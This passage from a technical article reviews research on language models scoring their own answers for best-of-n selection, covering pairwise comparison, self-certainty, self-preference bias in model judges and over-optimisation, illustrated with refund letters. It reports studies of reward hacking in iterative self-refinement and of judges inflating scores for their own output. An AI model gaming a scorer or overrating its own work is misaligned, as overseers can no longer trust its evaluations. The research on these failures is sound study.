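Here $a$ is the generator's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that the scorer accepts. The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. If a generator is right 60% of the time, and the scorer accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the gain is 22 percentage points. If the scorer instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points. A scorer that makes the same mistakes as the generator will have a high $f$, so it can accept nearly every right answer and still be of little use.

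Self-grading gave small gains on every task, the smallest in the study. Across all pairings of generator and scorer, checking helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 has usually checked its answer once already, so a second check is less likely to find any remaining mistake. However, the study covered only yes/no verdicts on single answers, and comparing answers gives better results.

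The scorer's grades also depend on what it reads. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that a long chain of reasoning can mislead the scorer, whether or not the scorer wrote it, which is a reason to show it only the finished answer. Starting a new conversation may not be enough by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, the model scored 27.1% in the conversation that produced the text and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that could easily be chance.

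### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could estimate to some extent whether their own answers were correct. Later work on self-correction raised doubts. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that answers often got worse when models revised their reasoning without outside feedback.

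*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can pick the best of their own answers. Models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo each wrote several answers to every question, then saw them together and chose the best without outside feedback. The tasks were school mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's pick was not significantly better than a random one.

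The small Llama-2-7B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 37.1% to 20.2% by choosing among its own answers. Llama-2-70B raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 56.4% on trivia, one of the two statistically significant gains, and from 44.0% to 46.2% on mathematics. The mathematics gain was too small to rule out chance, but it may well be real. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a fairly low temperature, so the answers in many sets probably agreed, leaving little to choose between.

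### Comparing its own answers two at a time

Tests from 2026 are more favourable, mainly because they have the model compare its answers. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models write 16 solutions to each programming or mathematics problem and choose one without running any code or seeing the correct answer. In the baseline, the model scored each solution separately from 1 to 10, while in the new method it read two solutions in one call and scored both on the same scale.

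A decisive win counts for more than a narrow one. The weight $w_{ij}$ of a comparison between solutions $i$ and $j$ is the gap between their two scores divided by 9, the largest gap possible. A small minimum weight ensures that near-ties still count for something. A solution's total is its weighted win rate,

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A solution that beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7 has a total of 0.86, although it won only half its comparisons. The system first makes sure that every solution meets a few opponents. It then spends its remaining calls on pairs with similar totals, where the order is least certain. On one set of programming problems, this raised accuracy to 76.3%, compared with 72.5% for random pairs.

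On CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, comparing answers raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% and of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. Comparing answers can take up to three times as many scoring calls as scoring them separately, so Singh and colleagues also tested both methods with the same total number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and scoring answers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 45% of programming problems using comparisons and about 33% using separate scores.

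Two problems show why separate scores did worse. On one, the model gave 12 of its 16 programs a perfect 10, and the system returned one that was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the programs in pairs, the system returned one with a faster method. On the other problem, only one of the 16 programs was correct. Scored separately, it got an 8 while a wrong program got a 10. In the paired comparisons, the correct program got a perfect total. The same kinds of ties and near-ties weakened the scores in Landesberg's study.

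The method also worked on more realistic software tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 real bug reports and feature requests, then judged them using only the report or request and the patches themselves. The first patch solved 26.3% of the cases, the patch that scored highest when each was graded separately solved 28.3%, and the patch that won comparisons with the others solved 33.3%.

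### OpenDeepThink

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as independent support for a similar approach, which it combines with rewriting. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20 programs for a contest problem and then judges them, again without test results or other outside feedback. In each round, the system compares every program with four others chosen at random, and each comparison produces a one-sentence critique of each program. The system then finds the scores that best explain the wins and losses, using the formula that links reward models to human preferences. That formula accounts for opponents' strength, so a win over a good program counts for more than a win over a bad one.

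The system drops the lowest quarter and has the model rewrite the rest using the critiques. It also keeps the original versions of the top quarter. After three rounds, a final set of ten comparisons per program decides the winner. Each problem takes about 285 calls.

To test the judging separately, the researchers took 500 pairs of the model's programs, each with one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem. A contest server had labelled them using hidden tests. When the model compared the two programs, it picked the correct one 86.2% of the time. When it judged the programs one at a time with a yes or no, it got both verdicts right for only 59.2% of the pairs. It approved 96.4% of the correct programs but also 37.8% of the incorrect ones.

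The gap between 86% and 59% overstates how much comparison improves selection. If the model approves both programs, a system can still pick one at random and be right half the time. Counting those picks, a system using separate verdicts would choose the correct program in about 79% of the pairs, about 7 points below comparison.

The next table gives the percentage of 192 contest problems solved, with the problems split into three groups by how often a single program by the model was correct.

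| Problems | Random pick | Top-ranked before rewriting | At least one of 20 correct | Winner after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 76 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Hard | 11 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 61 | 72 | 83 | 83 |

Before any rewriting, the ranking achieved 79% of the possible gain on medium problems but only 31% on hard ones. Self-grading was therefore weakest on the problems the model found hardest to solve, as expected from the argument about shared gaps.

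Zhou and colleagues also tried separate verdicts on the original programs for the hard problems, with 14 yes/no judgments of each. This solved 26% of the problems, slightly more than the 23% from comparisons, but took 280 scoring calls instead of 40. They contrast the 26% with their full system's 50%, but much of that difference comes from rewriting the programs. In a fairer test, they first had the model revise each program by itself for six rounds, which made the candidates almost as good on average as the full system's. Selecting among these by separate verdicts solved 41%.

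Results were weaker outside programming. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of selection and rewriting, while the accuracy of majority voting rose by 3.1 points. The top-ranked answer became more accurate in mathematics, biology and physics, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences and from 70% to 40% in a mixed "other" category. The researchers suggest that repeated selection amplifies noise where the judge can't reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

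The two large declines were measured on only eight and ten questions, so a few answers could account for them. They also include the effects of rewriting, so they don't show that a single round of selection would do worse than a random pick. Still, Landesberg's small tests are consistent with the declines, since comparing every pair of chat answers did worse than scoring each answer separately. The case for having a model compare its own answers is strong for programs and mathematics but much less certain for letters to customers.

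### A written score, the probability of "yes", and self-certainty

A model's score for its own answer can come from at least three sources: a grade the model writes, its reply to a yes/no question about the answer, or a number that software calculates from the probabilities the model computed while writing the answer.

A *written score* is the easiest to obtain. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested how well such scores match another model's. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples, then had it predict how GPT-5.4 would grade its own answers from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On one test set, the average error was about two points. Brief training on 160 prompts reduced it to about 1.3.

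Accurate grades in this sense don't guarantee good selection. A model's scores can be calibrated, matching its actual success rate on a question, without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured error across many prompts but did not test whether the model could pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

The *probability of "yes"* is finer than a written score. The prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct. The software then reads the probabilities of the two possible replies, instead of drawing one:

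$$s(y) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Two answers that would both get a "yes" can score 0.81 and 0.93, so exact ties are rare. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of scoring in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. Each model chose among four of its own answers without outside feedback, and a separately trained model judged whether the chosen answer was true.

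| Way of choosing | PaLM-2 Large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 48.2% | 67.2% |
| The same, averaged per token | 52.8% | 67.2% |
| Multiple choice among the answers | 58.3% | 72.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 59.1% | 67.8% |

Asking the model about its answers worked better than using the probability of the text, which penalises long answers. The best way of asking depended on the model. With multiple choice, the order of the options affects the result, and the model must pick one even if all of them are false. To address this, Ren and colleagues averaged over shuffled orders and tried adding a "none of the above" option.

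*Self-certainty* needs no further prompt. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\, p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The formula measures how far each distribution over next tokens is from uniform, where every token is equally likely, and averages this over the answer. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.12, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

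Kang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions about what a program will output. The table shows accuracy with 32 answers per question for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others.

| Method | LiveBench-Math | School mathematics | MATH | Program output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 17.7% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
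| Highest self-certainty | 22.0% | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Majority vote | 26.3% | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 26.7% | 91.0% | 64.1% | 50.9% |

Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty beat taking the first answer, but majority voting did better still on all four sets. The method in the last row combines the two by ranking the $N$ answers by self-certainty and giving the $r$-th answer $(N-r+1)^p$ votes. With 64 answers and $p = 1.2$, the value used in the table, the most certain answer gets 147 votes and the least certain gets one. This weighted vote improved on an ordinary vote by less than a point.

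Self-certainty is more useful where voting can't work, as in programming, where two correct answers rarely match. For both models tested, choosing among programs by self-certainty did better than generating one by always taking the most probable token.

Kang and colleagues liken self-certainty to a reward model because its accuracy keeps rising as the number of answers grows. On LiveBench-Math, accuracy was still rising at 64 answers, whereas other confidence measures levelled off or declined after 16. They didn't compare self-certainty's accuracy with a reward model's, so the similarity is only in the trend. They note that well-trained reward models can beat voting, which makes it unlikely that self-certainty would match a good one on these tasks.

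These experiments don't rank the three kinds of score, because none tested all three on the same answers. In practice, the choice may depend on which probabilities the model's provider makes available. Self-certainty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, and commercial services often provide much less. When Ren and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for at most five tokens with GPT-3 and none with GPT-4.

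### Why confidence cannot steer the choice

Self-certainty measures how strongly the model favoured some tokens over others while writing, and its formula doesn't include a rubric. If the shop wants warmer letters this week and shorter ones next week, self-certainty picks the same letter from the same candidates both times. A stock phrase can raise the score as easily as a true statement, so self-certainty may tend to select the most conventional letter. The shop could change the candidates by telling the generator to write warmly, but self-certainty might still rank the coldest of them first.

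The shop writes the yes-or-no question, so the probability of "yes" can reflect a criterion the shop chooses. It could ask whether the letter acknowledges the customer's disappointment, ask separately whether it names a next step, and weight the two results differently. Fan and colleagues got scores of this kind from Mistral-7B. But if the question is whether the letter is warm, a probability of 0.6 could mean that the letter is fairly warm or that the model can't tell. A written grade of 6 out of 10 at least refers to the letter's warmth, if the instruction describes the scale.

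A system that scores letters on criteria could still use self-certainty to break ties between letters with the same rubric total. This takes no extra model call, and the shop's criteria still determine the choice in every other case.

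## Scorers that favour their own model's answers and framing

*Self-preference* is a scorer's tendency to overrate its own output, or that of its model family, relative to other models' output. Suppose the shop has two models write refund letters and uses the first to score them all. High scores for the first model's letters aren't enough to show self-preference, because those letters may be better, or the scorer may be lenient with every letter.

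A measure from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separates these possibilities. It looks only at criteria that an answer really fails. For a scorer $J$ and a generator $G$, let $O(J,G)$ be the share of $G$'s failures that $J$ wrongly marks as satisfied. The self-preference ratio is

$$R(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

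Good answers can't raise the ratio, because it counts only the criteria that answers fail. General leniency raises the numerator and denominator together. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means that the scorer wrongly approves its own failures twice as often as other models' failures. The denominator excludes models from the scorer's own family because including them would make the comparison less clear.

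### Twelve scorers on three benchmarks

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models answer the same prompts and grade one another's answers, one yes/no criterion at a time. Software can check the criteria in two of the three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the researchers used 177 programming problems, and the scorer judged whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has physician-written criteria that software can't check, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models, one from each family, as the reference.

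| Scorer | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 46% | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 74% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 77% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 79% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 67% | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 79% | 1.06 |
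| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 65% | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 91% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 97% | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 95% | 0.93 |

Objective criteria did not remove the bias. Eight of the 12 ratios on LiveCodeBench are clearly above 1. Eleven are above 1 on IFEval, though only two exceed it by more than chance could explain.

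GPT-5 has both the highest ratio on code and the highest accuracy. Its programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly approved 128 of those failures, or 38%. It wrongly approved 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so the ratio of the two rates is 20. The 128 mistakes lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points because it gave about 68,000 verdicts in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 also approved 38% of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it approved 22% of other models' failures.

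A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, which could raise the ratio without any favouritism. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with one fairly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio dropped to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. This comparison is still imperfect, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may miss the same mistakes when judging its own program that it missed when writing it.

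On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues measured how much each scorer moved each model's total, after adjusting for the scorer's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own total by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6, while Gemma 3 12B lowered its own by 2.1. The reference panel contained a model from every family, which probably hid some of the bias. Leaving the scorer's own family out of the panel raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

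Pairwise comparison on IFEval produced much stronger self-preference than grading against criteria did, perhaps because it puts the scorer's own answer next to another model's. To save money, the researchers left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of the pairwise test.

A vote among five scorers from different families lowered the ratio from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. Voting can't remove all of the bias, partly because scorers make some of the same mistakes. On criteria that every model's answer had failed, the five scorers agreed more often than chance would predict. Only one verdict was right on these criteria, so that agreement must come from shared errors.

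### Ranking medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested newer models. Eight of them answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The bias for one answer is

$$D = \text{average rank from the seven other scorers} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other scorers placed the same answers. Because both placements are for the same text, writing better answers does not in itself increase this difference. It ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

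Claude Opus 5's moderate-looking bias of 0.97 was close to the largest possible, because the other scorers already ranked its answers second on average. Opus ranked its own answer above the rival's in 99.4% of its comparisons, and much of that preference was deserved.

Changing the scorers' instructions made little difference to their bias. The scorers had graded five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, before ranking. When they ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places. Hiding the models' names is a weak safeguard, since showing them on 200 questions reduced the bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

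Scores and ranks sometimes gave different results. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other scorers did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was probably strict with every answer, which makes comparing raw scores between scorers misleading.

Physicians have not yet graded the answers, so the study can't show which scorers are right when they disagree. A model may rank its own answer highly because the same idea of a good medical answer guided both its writing and its grading.

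Self-preference varies between scorers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, nine favoured the other answer, and three were close to neutral. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses leading models as graders, found no strong pattern of self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human judgements and six unrelated scorers as a baseline, and found self-preference in most pairs of related scorer and generator.

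### The effect of labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed a test that writing style could not affect. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

Seven models gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but most other models also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each scorer, and left out two scorers that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent marks. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 when those two scorers were included.

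A bias returned when the prompt said whether the scorer or another language model had made a selection. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and the difference was about the same whether the label was true or false. For six of the ten scorers, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them below it. When the researchers repeated the test with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

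Ansari and colleagues found almost the opposite when they revealed authorship, but their scorers saw a list of eight model names, while Chae and colleagues' scorers saw one selection and were told plainly that it was their own. The effect of revealing authorship may well depend on how it is revealed. A scoring prompt doesn't need to mention the author.

### The case that much of the effect is an artefact

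If a model gets a hard mathematics problem wrong and must then choose between its own answer and a correct one, it may not be able to tell which is right. It then picks more or less at random and chooses its own answer half the time. A study that counts such choices will report strong self-preference, even though the model might have picked another model's wrong answer just as often.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping in another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

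$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

with the same competing answer in both cases. They repeated four earlier studies this way, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had favoured its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 28% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more.

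The reductions vary widely around the average, partly because models that came out biased against themselves count as reductions of more than 100%. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points. Larger models generally kept more of the bias. The objection also applies less to Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which already compares how a scorer treats its own failures with how it treats others' failures.

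*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Scorers still favoured their own answers unfairly, mainly on questions they had answered badly.

### When one model writes every candidate

In the simplest form of best-of-n, all the candidates come from one model, so the scorer has no rival's answers to treat unfairly. One can write the score of candidate $i$ as

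$$S_i = q_i + b + d_i$$

where $q_i$ is its quality, $b$ is a bonus that every candidate receives, and $d_i$ is an error that differs between candidates. A bonus of 2 turns scores of 7, 6 and 5 into 9, 8 and 7, and the same letter wins. The bonus matters only if the shop uses a cut-off, such as a minimum for tone, or if it pushes several letters to the top of the scale and creates ties. Otherwise only $d_i$ can change the winner.

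The rate at which a scorer misses its own model's failures is therefore more useful here than the self-preference ratio, which is a poor guide. On code, that rate was 38% for both GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose one program fails four tests, another fails one, and the scorer misses 38% of failures at random. On average, it will detect 2.5 failures in the first program and 0.6 in the second. The better program still scores higher, but the gap is 1.9 failures instead of 3, so chance can reverse the order more easily. If the scorer's misses cluster in one kind of program, it will keep choosing that kind.

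Self-preference is stronger in pairwise comparison, but this is also no reason to avoid comparing two candidates when both come from the scorer's own model.

### A taste for familiar phrasing

One possible source of uneven errors is *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the tokens an average probability of 50% (using the geometric mean), and a perplexity of 4 means 25%. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

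*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the scorers it tested favoured text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. A scorer's apparent preference for its own work might therefore be a preference for predictable text.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this bias in four families of open models. Each scorer judged answers from a larger or smaller model in its own family and from models in other families, but never its own answers. An answer received 3 to 8 percentage points more support from a scorer in its own family than from the other scorers. Scorers also found text from their own family more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Statistically adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity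 caused the effect.

Other results suggest that perplexity plays a more limited role. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a scorer choose between answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and the scorer's preference. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at answers with low perplexity, the open models still showed self-preference on code, with a ratio of 1.48.

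A scorer with this bias would, like self-certainty, tend to pick the most conventional letter. It might score a sentence that answers the customer's particular complaint lower than "We apologise for any inconvenience", because the specific sentence is less predictable. However, most of this evidence comes from comparisons between different models. Several letters by one model probably differ less in perplexity, which would make the effect smaller.

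### Criteria that repeat the model's assumptions

A model that writes its own rubric can build its assumptions into the scoring. For self-written rubrics, Sun and colleagues instructed the model to read only the prompt, sketch what a strong answer would cover, and turn the sketch into four to seven criteria. If the sketch contains a mistaken assumption, the criteria will reward candidates that share it.

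Suppose a customer writes, "Can I still return this?" without saying whether the item is damaged. The model writes a criterion that the letter should explain the 30-day limit, based on the assumption that the customer has changed their mind. Seven of the eight letters are based on the same assumption. The eighth includes a question about whether the item arrived faulty, which could entitle the customer to a refund after 30 days. It loses a point for not explaining the limit, so the scorer rejects the most useful letter even though it has applied the rubric correctly.

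The risk grows if the model sees an answer before it writes the criteria. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system in which one step extracts the user's requirements from a conversation and a second step checks the work against them. Letting the first step read the assistant's earlier messages cut the score on mathematics from 80% to 40%, and on code from 53% to 11%. Doing everything in one step with those messages in view scored 55% on mathematics. The two-step system probably did worse because its second step treated the distorted requirements as correct. These were single trials, but they support writing the criteria before the model sees any candidate.

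### Scoring in the same conversation

If scoring happens in the same conversation that produced an answer, the scorer also sees the model's explanation of why the answer is good. In an early study of the consequences, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 both judge and rewrite 23 college application essays. As judge, it graded each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and gave an overall score and advice. As author, it then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human annotators graded every version with the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions.

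The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Scores from a second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only the current essay, stayed close to the human scores. The gap also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if one of them saw more text as a result. This suggests that the main cause was the history they shared, not its length. Grammar was the only criterion on which the judge and the human graders both kept reporting improvement.

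GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. The study examines repeated rewriting, which gives a model more opportunity to drift than a single round of selection. It still shows that the same model, with the same rubric, can grade quite differently depending on what else it reads.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that when models rated code in the conversation where they had just written it, they raised their scores more for wrong code than for right code. Simply telling models that they had written the code had little effect. Because this kind of bias raises some scores more than others, it can change which candidate wins.

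A fresh conversation does not always help much. In a series of tests on planted errors, described in the previous section, one review in the same conversation and one in a fresh conversation scored about the same. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a clearer difference when the model reviewed the text twice in the original conversation. The second review scored 21.7% on the same measure of missed errors and false alarms, against 28.6% for a review in a fresh conversation.

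### Errors that models share

A new conversation doesn't change the information stored in a model. The previous section's scorer, which wrongly puts the return period at 60 days, can even do worse than chance. If three of eight letters correctly say 30 days and the rest say 60, it will pick a wrong one, whereas a random choice would have a three in eight chance of being right.

A scorer from another family helps only if its errors are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models,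 even when they came from different companies.

Grading against a rubric shows a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with Jev, a different kind of model for such judgements. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that Jev made confidently.

### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is to score the letter in a fresh conversation that contains only the finished letter and the material needed for grading. This removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the phrasing will still be familiar to the model, and it will still lack any knowledge it lacked when writing.

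A sufficiently capable scorer from another model family can catch some errors that the generator's own model misses. In Song's test with planted errors, one review by the model that wrote the texts and one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. A small outside model did no better than the original one. The comparison is also less certain because the records of the original model's reviews contain none of its raw output.

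If the candidates come from several families, the shop should avoid a scorer related to any of them, or use a panel that represents each family equally. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise results changed when a panel balanced by family was replaced with one of a different make-up.

Asking the scorer to reason before giving a verdict is a less dependable fix. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that reasoning reduced undeserved self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including increases in Qwen models. In Pombal and colleagues' study, setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason raised its accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

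Human-written criteria address the assumptions that a model would put into its own rubric, and the large gains on RubricBench suggest that they are worth the effort. But a scorer can still apply a good criterion unevenly, as the results with objective criteria showed. The shop could sensibly start by having staff write the rubric for late returns and having the scorer judge each letter in a fresh conversation. It could then run a scorer from another model family on a sample of requests and have staff judge the letters where the two scorers choose differently. Agreement between the scorers is weaker evidence, because both may have made the same mistake.

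## What happens as the number of candidates grows

When bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues apply this idea, the *winner's curse*, to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The answer with the highest score is usually better than average, but the scorer is also likely to have overrated it.

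Suppose the true quality of the shop's letters has a standard deviation of one point, and the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have the same standard deviation. On average, the winner of four letters scores 1.5 points above the average letter but is 0.7 points better. The winner of 64 scores 3.3 points above average and is 1.7 points better. The score overstates the winner's advantage by more than twice as much with 64 letters as with four, but the shop still gains from the extra letters, as the earlier formula for the normal case predicts.

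Quality can fall as the number of candidates grows if the scorer makes a few very large errors. Suppose one letter in 100 promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe, and the scorer gives every such letter a perfect 10. The chance of drawing at least one is 4% with four letters, 47% with 64 and 99% with 512. As the shop draws more letters, the winning score rises while the letters it sends get worse. This is *over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking.

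### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-n changes how often each of the generator's answers appears. If the generator writes an answer with probability $p$, best-of-n returns it with probability at most $np$. The *KL divergence* measures the overall change:

$$D = \sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes answer $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ is the probability that best-of-n returns it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits Beirami and colleagues with this bound:

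$$D \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound is 0.64 nats for four candidates, 3.17 for 64 and 5.24 for 512. This means that, on a geometric average, best-of-4 makes the answers it returns at most 1.9 times as likely as they would be without selection, and best-of-64 makes them at most 24 times as likely.

The bound grows slowly, but it doesn't show whether the output has moved towards better or worse answers. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, where the scorer wrongly gives the second a 1 and the others a 0. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the distribution by 0.28 nats and lowers the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% moves it by only 0.013 nats but raises the average overrating to 0.40.

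If the difference between score and true quality always lies within a range of width $M$, the average overrating can change by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence. This limit is often too loose to be useful. When scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. The limit for four candidates is then 1.13, but the average overrating on that scale can never exceed 1.

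### An example with five answers

Wahi also works through a case in which a generator can write only five answers, and compares two faulty scorers.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Rare-error scorer | Common-error scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

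The rare-error scorer scores answers a, b and c almost correctly but badly overrates d and e. The common-error scorer scores every answer almost correctly except a, the most common one.

To find what best-of-n returns, list the answers from lowest to highest score. Let $F_i$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than answer $i$, with $F_0 = 0$. Answer $i$ wins if every draw scores no higher than $i$ and at least one draw is $i$ itself, which has probability

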